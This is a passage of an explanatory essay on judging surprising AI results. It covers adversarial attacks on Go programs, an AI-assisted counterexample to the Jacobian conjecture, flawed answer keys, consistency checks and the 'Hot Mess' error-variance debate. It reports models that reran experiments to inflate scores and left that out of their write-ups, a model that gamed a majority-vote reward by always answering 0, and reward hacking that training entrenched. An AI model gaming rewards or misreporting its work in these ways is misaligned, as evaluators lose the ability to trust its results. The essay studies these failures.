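2. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
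3. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run this network on any position but did not use its internal weights.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that did not search. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

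They repeated the training against the corrected program. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, more than enough for superhuman play. When KataGo examined 10 million, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

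The attacker was a poor Go player, and human amateurs could beat it. Its moves would have looked weak by ordinary standards, but it had learned them because they worked against KataGo. For most of a typical losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the attacker. No set of Elo ratings can represent this, because ratings put players in a single order.

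The rate of mistakes a program makes in normal games can also mislead a forecaster. Suppose a program mishandles a position that arises in only 1 of 10,000 games. The problem will barely affect its record, but an opponent who can bring about that position in 97 games out of 100 may win nearly all of those 97. Errors that an opponent chooses can do much more damage than random ones, whether they are mistakes in a game or flipped bits in a message.

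People could use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone.

### Attempts to repair the programs

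From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with a ring attack under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move.

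Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and tried two others. In one, they ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. The other used a different type of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its network judged whether a group of stones was safe by a local rule that failed for large groups, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, which processes the board differently. With enough search, the new program played at about the level of the best humans.

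| Program under attack | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
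| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and the rules against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing. Most of the other successful attacks were variations on the ring.

The defences made attacks harder, and so did more search. With more search, the new attacker's win rate fell from 81 to 4 per cent. *Beyond the Board* reports that the ring attack won only 27 per cent of games against the December 2023 version when that version searched 65,536 positions per move. But training against known attacks did not protect the programs from new ones, which often took little computing power to find. The new attacker in the nine-round experiment used less than 5 per cent as much as the program it beat.

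The vision transformer failed too, so the original type of network was probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against itself. Such a program may rarely encounter the positions it evaluates wrongly, because its opponent makes the same errors and so doesn't steer the game toward them. They did not test this explanation directly, and a much larger transformer might still have solved the problem. Tseng and colleagues note that even human novices can easily learn to defend against the ring attack.

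## Judging AI results that nobody anticipated

The final score of a game shows whether a program played well enough. AI systems now also give unexpected answers in mathematics and physics, where there is no final score, and the people judging these answers often could not have produced them. They may not need that ability if an answer is easier to check than to find, because they can check the answer itself and ignore how the system reached it.

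### A counterexample that anyone can check

A *polynomial map* turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its *Jacobian determinant* measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around a point. If the determinant is not zero there, the map sends no two points in that region to the same place. The Jacobian conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map sends no two points anywhere to the same place, and a second polynomial map can undo it.

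In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, in the casual post on X that gave Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* its title. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. With the variables renamed, the map sends $(x,y,z)$ to these three numbers:

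$$\begin{aligned}&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\&y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\&2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{aligned}$$

The check has two parts. Routine differentiation shows that the determinant is −2 at every point. School arithmetic shows that the map sends three different points, $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$, to the same point, $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. For the second of the three, for example, the last formula gives $2+4.5-6.5=0$. Since the map sends three points to one, no map can undo it, and the conjecture is false. Ramos and colleagues confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle, and others published checks in Lean, another proof checker, on the day of the announcement.

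A quick check shows that an answer is right, but not whether it came from skill or luck. A program that guesses at random will eventually open Yudkowsky's combination lock, and each guess takes only a moment to check. To rule out luck, the evaluator also needs to know that random guesses would almost never succeed.

Tao considers it very unlikely that brute force would find this map. For three general polynomials of degree seven, the determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero. (Tao's post gives 1,299, an arithmetical slip.) The polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. The map's actual formulas have degrees seven, six and four, which still leaves 679 conditions on only 239 coefficients.

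These counts are not probabilities, because a simple map such as $(x,\ y+x^2,\ z)$ meets every condition but is easy to undo, so it is not a counterexample. Written out in full, the counterexample's formulas contain 16 terms, with whole-number coefficients between −12 and 12. A program given those terms and drawing each coefficient at random from that range would hit this counterexample about once in $10^{22}$ attempts. The chance of finding any counterexample is higher because others exist, but a program starting from scratch would also have to find the right terms.

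The check therefore shows that the map is right, and the odds make it very unlikely that noise produced it. The evaluator can infer skill from the correct answer, whereas the forecaster in the queen-sacrifice example inferred from the opponent's skill that the move was good. The check does not show how much of the skill was the model's and how much belonged to the people who chose the question and directed the work.

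Mathematicians were sure of the counterexample before they understood it. Tao's later explanation starts with a typical cubic polynomial, which is a product of three linear factors. It can be split into one linear factor and one quadratic in three ways, depending on which linear factor stands alone. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic, just as the map sends three points to one place. But a small change to the cubic moves each root only slightly, so if the linear factor and the quadratic share no root, it remains clear which root belongs to which factor. Nearby pairs therefore give different cubics.

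To get from there to the counterexample, Tao restricts the problem to a three-dimensional slice, which turns out to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for that last step. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain why the formulas contain the terms they do but leave the coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction produces the coefficients by direct calculation.

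### When the marking key is wrong

Most research questions have no check as simple as this, so evaluators compare a system's answers with those of experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Most require applying known techniques to a new case, which takes expertise but not a breakthrough. To make marking automatic, the researchers asked for numerical answers that would be hard to guess.

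OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, got 49 of the 50 right at a cost of about $2.30 each. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

The better a model is, the more likely it is that a disagreement with the answer key comes from an error in the key. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 per cent of problems, the model's errors are independent of the key's, and the two never give the same wrong answer. A model that is wrong on 30 per cent of problems will be right in only about 10 per cent of its disagreements with the key. A model that is wrong on 2 per cent will be right in about 71 per cent of them, so an evaluator who always trusts the key will mark it down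 mostly for correct answers.

That is a reason to recheck the key, but not to accept the model's answer without checking. In a separate test without web access, Astra missed three more problems, wrongly rejecting two of them as impossible. The experts did not have to trust its answers, because a conflicting answer gave them a reason to recheck their own working, which is much easier than solving a new problem. However, rechecking only the disagreements misses cases where the model and the expert make the same mistake.

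Some disagreements came from the questions. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, and they changed the marking to accept the systems' choices. With web access, Astra missed only one problem, which asks for an equation that would produce a given curve and has a solution that involves some wordplay. No other system solved it either.

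Other physics tests have had similar trouble with marking. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts who regraded leading benchmarks found broken evaluations and models close to the maximum score. Even a correct answer key only checks the final answer. *PHYRD* (2026), a collection of 106 problems based on published physics research, points out that numerical agreement does not prove that an analytical argument is valid. Getting a hard-to-guess number right is good evidence that the method worked this time, but a flawed method may fail on the next problem.

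### Results that shrink under inspection

The experts who rechecked Astra's answers found that it had done better than they first thought. An experiment at the research group Epoch AI had the opposite result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. The benchmark was *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization*, a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

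OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method also slowed training, and when the researchers allowed for this, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' own write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. Both write-ups also described the methods in detail, although the methods had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

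Suppose a useless method produces scores that vary around the old average with a standard deviation of one point. On average, a single run will show no gain, but the best of ten runs will show a gain of about 1.5 points, and the best of 20 about 1.9. To remove this effect, the evaluator can count every run, or choose the best version and retrain it from the start. Repeated attempts could not have made a false counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture pass, because that check does not involve chance.

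A model can also get a good result by reproducing a method from its training data. By the time Epoch finished its write-up, newer models were available whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, without citing a source for the idea. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can discover things therefore has to check whether its training data already contained the idea, as well as whether its result is real.

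### Checking answers against each other

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but argues that such tasks are only a narrow part of research. Many important questions have no known answer to check a result against. For example, nobody knows the true value of most chess positions, and a forecast for 2040 can't be checked until then.

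*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes comparing a system's answers with each other. The evaluator asks several questions whose true answers must have a known relationship. For example, if a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. If the answers violate this relationship, at least one is wrong, although the evaluator may not know which.

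Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero on changes that should not affect its evaluation of a position. Leela scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale.

| What should not change the evaluation | Positions | Evaluation changed by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
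| Playing Leela's own recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some mattered. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to zero because White could now force checkmate. Even a novice who could not have found the right move could see that the two evaluations were inconsistent.

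Letting Leela examine eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When the researchers used a program to search for problem positions, they found up to nine times as many large failures as they did by random testing. People also found KataGo's weaknesses by deliberately looking for them.

Fluri and colleagues applied the same idea to forecasts by two OpenAI language models. The chances that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100 per cent, rewording a question should not change the answer, and the predicted world record for the 100 metres should never get slower over time. GPT-4 broke these rules badly in 11 to 16 per cent of cases, and GPT-3.5-turbo in 31 to 53 per cent. In a test of Bayes' rule, even GPT-4 failed badly 59 per cent of the time. Variation between repeated runs accounted for less than a fifth of the bad failures in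 the rewording test. GPT-3.5-turbo also made bail decisions for 1,560 real suspects and for invented versions of them with different criminal records. In 78 cases, it refused bail to the real suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the forecasting test to ten checks and measured each failure by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. Suppose a model gives each of the two main US parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the presidency. A bettor could sell the model two tickets for 60 cents each, one for each party, that pay $1 if that party wins. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

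Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score, for which lower is better, ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. The correlation reached 0.92 for one check on conditional probabilities but was close to zero for other checks. Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

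Paleka and colleagues then adjusted one model's forecasts to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used to adjust them, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

A forecaster can easily be consistent and wrong. One who answers "50 per cent" to everything passes the checks on rewording and on opposite outcomes. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass all four tests in the table. The know-nothing forecaster of Kasparov's moves is perfectly calibrated but has the same weakness.

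More checks make it harder for a system that knows nothing to pass, but a system with a coherent but false picture of the world could still pass them all. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) makes the same point about experts. Two experts who disagree cannot both be completely right, but two who agree on everything may both be right or both be wrong. The risk of a shared error is greater when a single model supplies both opinions, as in the tests of ten models in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), because a model that misunderstands a concept may produce a bad example of it and then approve the example.

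### Can people learn from the surprise?

If a system's unexpected choices follow a pattern, people who study some of them should get better at predicting others, whereas studying past lottery draws would not help them predict later ones. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

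They began by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines that it had considered and rejected. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that were stronger in the preferred line, or weaker if the plan was to avoid something. Each pattern was a possible concept. They then used two filters:

1. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept if this version learned to choose the stronger program's moves in new positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
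2. To test whether it was new, they checked whether they could reconstruct the pattern more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those that were left.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each attempted puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, with no explanation in words. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers had assigned the puzzles to the first or last stage at random.

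| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 out of 12 | 5 out of 12 |
| 2 | 4 out of 12 | 7 out of 12 |
| 3 | 3 out of 12 | 5 out of 12 |
| 4 | 6 out of 16 | 7 out of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but with eight rises and two falls, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is probably still real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

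The cause of the gain is also unclear. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. To test for this with the weaker version of AlphaZero, the researchers also trained it on randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less. They did not make the same comparison with the grandmasters, although they argue that players this strong already look for unusual ideas.

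One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero instead played it to g5, where a pawn could attack it, and then retreated to e3. This drew the pawn forward and weakened the position of Black's king, although the detour seems to waste time. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would have lost if the pawn had not moved. A grandmaster who sees this line can check why the surprising move works instead of relying on AlphaZero's reputation.

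The scores alone do not show that AlphaZero's moves were good, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. People can also learn to predict a program's mistakes, as a Go player with enough examples could learn when KataGo will wrongly evaluate a ring of stones as safe. Learning therefore helps distinguish a pattern from noise, but the evaluator still needs results or analysis to show that the pattern is worth copying. Failure to learn would not have proved that the moves were noise, since some good ideas may be too complicated to learn from a few examples.

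### High scores for the wrong goal

A skilled system is likely to achieve the goal it actually pursues, which may not be the one its evaluators had in mind. For example, a parent who plays chess well but wants their child to win can lose on purpose. AI researchers call it *specification gaming* when a system does well on the stated measure without doing the intended task. They also call it *reward hacking* when the measure is a reward in training.

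*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example that also shows how a consistency check can fail. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on science questions without giving it the right answers. They had it attempt each question several times and rewarded answers that matched the majority.

After 846 training steps, the model was answering 0 to unrelated questions. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out in its reasoning that this would take 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a question about a spinning wheel. The model could answer both questions, but training rewarded it when its attempts agreed, and giving the same answer every time was the surest way to achieve that. All its attempts did agree, so it received the full reward.

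Training a model to be consistent can also strengthen its existing bad habits. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested several such training methods on models with known faults, including reward hacking. Among models with 7 to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), 58 per cent of training runs reduced reward hacking. Among models with 70 billion, none of the runs did, and reward hacking increased by 23 per cent on average. The researchers suspect that larger models exploit the reward more coherently, so the habit persists when a task is reworded. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, accepts that consistent behaviour does not guarantee honesty, but argues that a deceptive strategy becomes harder to keep up as the range of checks grows.

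Epoch's two models are another case, because rerunning a useless method raises its score without improving the method. Owen and Bye call this probable reward hacking, but they are unsure how much it reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. OpenAI has acknowledged that Sol sometimes cheats. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, notes that this admission appears in Sol's documentation and that Sol had just set a record on a coding benchmark.

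Greater skill can therefore make a high score weaker evidence of good work. Suppose a weak system finds a real improvement 10 per cent of the time and inflates its score in 1 per cent of its failures. About 92 per cent of its high scores are genuine. A stronger system finds a real improvement 20 per cent of the time but inflates its score in 40 per cent of its failures. It gets high scores almost five times as often, but only 38 per cent of them are genuine.

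Reading the system's reasoning may not solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a reward based only on final answers cannot distinguish a real derivation from an imitation of one. Even when an evaluator also rewards the individual steps, a model can learn to write convincing steps unrelated to how it reached its answer.

The Jacobian counterexample does not have this problem. A map with a constant non-zero determinant that sends three points to the same place refutes the conjecture, whatever goal Fable was pursuing. But a training score only estimates how good a method is, so a system can raise the score without improving the method. Epoch's researchers found the inflated results by reading the two models' transcripts as well as their write-ups, and left the gains from reruns out of the final figures.

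## Are AI failures random or directed at a goal?

When an AI system does something its developers neither wanted nor expected, it may have made a random error, or it may have been pursuing a goal they did not intend. Developers can often remove random errors by running the system several times and combining the results, but this does not help with a failure that happens in every run.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and each answer has an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If it answers the same question five times, the majority will be right 94 per cent of the time. With 11 answers, the majority will be right 98.8 per cent of the time. A second model also gets 20 per cent of the questions wrong, but always the same ones, so the majority of its answers will be right 80 per cent of the time regardless of repetition. Developers can often notice the first model's mistakes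 because its other answers to the same question will usually differ. Repetition won't reveal the second model's mistakes because its answers always agree.

Most real models fall somewhere in between. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, uses a standard formula for the number of independent attempts that $N$ related attempts are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

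Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. If $\rho$ is 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones, and adding more attempts can never raise that number above 3.3.

Running a model several times sometimes does almost nothing to reduce its errors. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models predicted how individuals would vote. Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of voters. For the group that the models represented worst, using five runs instead of one left the number of errors about the same.

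Asking several models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote among them was right on 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

A mistake can recur without being directed at a goal. The models in the legal test seem to have had the same misconceptions, and nothing suggests that they were trying to mislead anyone. Repeating a task can separate random errors from recurring ones. But to tell whether a recurring error comes from a misconception or a goal, the observer has to change the circumstances, as the experimenter does by moving the mouse's cheese.

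### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure, random or goal-directed, becomes more common as models grow more capable and take on harder tasks. They did the research in an Anthropic fellowship programme in the summer of 2025. The title comes from co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 idea that the more intelligent something is, the less well a single goal explains its behaviour.

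They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models on several kinds of task:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge
- 500 programming problems from SWE-bench, which checks each solution with a series of automatic tests
- questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

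They ran each task at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, this meant putting the question after ten different random sets of example questions, with three runs for each set. They then split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* measures how much the individual answers differ from their average. Statisticians normally estimate these quantities by training a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues ran the same trained model repeatedly. *Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's error that varies between repeated runs of the same task:

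$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

For a set of questions, they add up all the variances and divide by the sum of all the errors.

For example, a question might have four options, A to D, of which A is correct. We can represent each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The squared error of answering B is then 2, because its list differs from the correct one by 1 in two places.

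A model that answers A half the time and B half the time has an average answer of (½, ½, 0, 0). The squared distance from this to the right answer is ¼ + ¼, so the squared bias is 0.5. Each individual answer is the same squared distance from the average, so the variance is also 0.5 and accounts for half of the error.

| Answers in repeated runs | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
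| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| B, C and D equally often, never A | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The second and third models get the same score, although one has narrowed the question down to two options and the other is guessing blindly. The fourth model scores 0.9 even though it makes the same mistake every time it fails. When a model's wrong answers are all the same, its score equals its accuracy, so a rare failure looks random by this measure even if it always takes the same form.

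In their main results for multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues measure error with logarithms instead of squares. They report that squared error gave qualitatively similar results.

They also tested averaging by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. As expected from theory, averaging $E$ answers divided the variance by $E$ and left the bias unchanged. If the model that alternates between A and B averages eight answers, its variance falls from 0.5 to about 0.06 and its error-incoherence falls to 0.11, but its squared bias stays at 0.5. An agent that acts in the world often cannot average its attempts, because it cannot undo one before making the next.

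### Longer reasoning, larger models and harder questions

Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding was that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. It started lowest and rose fastest for o3-mini, and started higher but rose more slowly for o4-mini.

Models may reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared different runs of the same question. They split each question's runs at the median reasoning length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Telling a model to reason for longer, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

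Model size had a less clear effect on error-incoherence and predicted it less well than reasoning length did. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 5,700 MMLU questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent because variance fell faster than bias. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster, so error-incoherence rose, although the researchers call this trend noisy. Error-incoherence also rose with size on the hardest MMLU questions for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models.

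Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a long, narrow bowl. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

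The other evidence is a survey that Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023. Four people drew up lists of 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the people ranking coherence judged how well a single set of goals explains an entity's behaviour, which is different from whether its errors vary between runs.

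In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Is incoherent the right word?

RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the study confuses its technical measure of incoherence with the ordinary meaning of the word. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is bad at pursuing goals. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Almost all of its error is variance, so its incoherence score is close to 1, but this does not show that it will be bad at pursuing goals that harm people. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count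 as highly coherent under the same measure.

One of the study's authors agreed in the comments that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The study now says "error-incoherence" in places where it originally said "incoherence".

Sohl-Dickstein accepted that the blog post had been hasty and apologised for it, but defended the study. He agreed with RobertM about the broken model, but replied that the other model would put people in a much better position, because any unintended goal it pursued would vary between runs and over time. He made an exception for a model whose training had directly rewarded a harmful goal.

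That model seems reassuring because it makes so few errors, not because its errors vary. Its low error rate is reassuring only if the tests resemble the situations in which it could do harm. RobertM also objects that the study assumes AI systems do not hide their real aims. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a system that did so would count as biased, because it would consistently cause an outcome people do not want. But the runs in which it behaves well add nothing to the bias. If it acted on its real aim in one run out of 100, always in the same way, its error-incoherence on that task would be 0.99.

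David Johnston, commenting on RobertM's post, made a better case for the study's relevance. Many people who worry about AI expect a system's abilities to carry over to new situations more reliably than the goals its developers intended. Such a system should usually fail consistently, because it is good at finding the best action for its wrong goal and seldom has reason to choose another. If capable models mostly fail inconsistently, that is some evidence against this view, though Johnston considers it extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems.

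### Do larger models really fail less consistently?

RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about what the experiments found. RobertM says that in most of them, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein says that error-incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three settings, the survey and the small networks, and that only the language models give a mixed result. But only the language-model experiments measured how general-purpose AI systems fail.

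RobertM doubts that the small networks are relevant, because their bias came from a lack of ability and not from a tendency to pursue the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that trends in small systems have often continued in large ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. However, his examples are trends in a model's total error, and the study's own experiments differed in how the split between bias and variance changed.

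*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found a more basic problem with the measure. When a model simply picks an option, the logarithmic formula gives a result close to

$$\frac{\text{share of answers that differ from the most common one}}{\text{share of answers that are wrong}}$$

If the most common answer is right, these two shares are equal and the score is close to 1, no matter how rarely the model makes a mistake.

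Suppose a small model gives the right answer, A, 20 per cent of the time and the wrong answer, B, 80 per cent of the time. It scores 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A larger model answers A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and scores 1. The two models are equally consistent, because each gives its favourite answer 80 per cent of the time. The larger model scores four times as high only because its favourite answer is right.

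The researchers then tried four other measures of inconsistency. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, for which error-incoherence had risen. This leaves little support for the idea that larger language models fail less consistently. The finding about reasoning length is harder to explain away in this way, because models are less accurate on questions they reason about for longer, and lower accuracy tends to reduce error-incoherence.

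### Does longer reasoning cause the inconsistency?

Some readers thought the finding about reasoning length was obvious. One argued that harder tasks produce more accidental mistakes but shouldn't make a model pursue a wrong goal more often, so a larger share of the errors must be accidental.

Another critic accepted the correlation but argued that it might come from the questions rather than the models. Difficulty seems not to be the explanation, since longer runs were less consistent even on the *same* question. But a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support any of them, so answers would vary more in longer runs whatever model was answering. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show how many options plausible arguments of each length can support.

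A third critic thought that the study had merged several kinds of failure that need different remedies:

1. The agent reads an important instruction early on, but the instruction has lost its influence by the time it matters. Repeating it just before the decision should prevent the failure.
2. The agent never looks for information that would have revealed the danger. Giving it a way to ask, and prompting it to do so, should help.
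3. The agent has the relevant information and acts badly anyway, because its training gave it the wrong priorities. Neither remedy would work.

The critic expects the first kind to explain most of the inconsistency in long tasks, but has not tested this. The proposed tests would show more about an agent's goals than error-incoherence can, because they involve changing the circumstances and seeing whether the failure goes away.

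The study also leaves out an important kind of directed failure. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, one from a model failing to learn its training goal and the other from developers training it on the wrong goal. They believe their tasks contained no meaningful amount of the second. Specification gaming belongs to this second part. For example, the small model that learned to answer 0 to unrelated questions would have an error-incoherence of 0. If developers do reward the wrong thing, Hägele and colleagues expect this part of the bias to dominate as models become more capable and the other errors shrink. They therefore think their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important.

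### Varied actions and constant results

Whether an agent seems consistent depends on what the observer measures. If Kasparov played a hundred games against a weak player, he might play different moves in each game and win every one. Someone who measured only his moves might think he was playing at random, even though the result was always the same.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, keep the two apart. Their measure of *trajectory consistency* compares which actions an agent takes in repeated runs, and in what order. Their measure of *outcome consistency* for a task is

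$$(2p-1)^2$$

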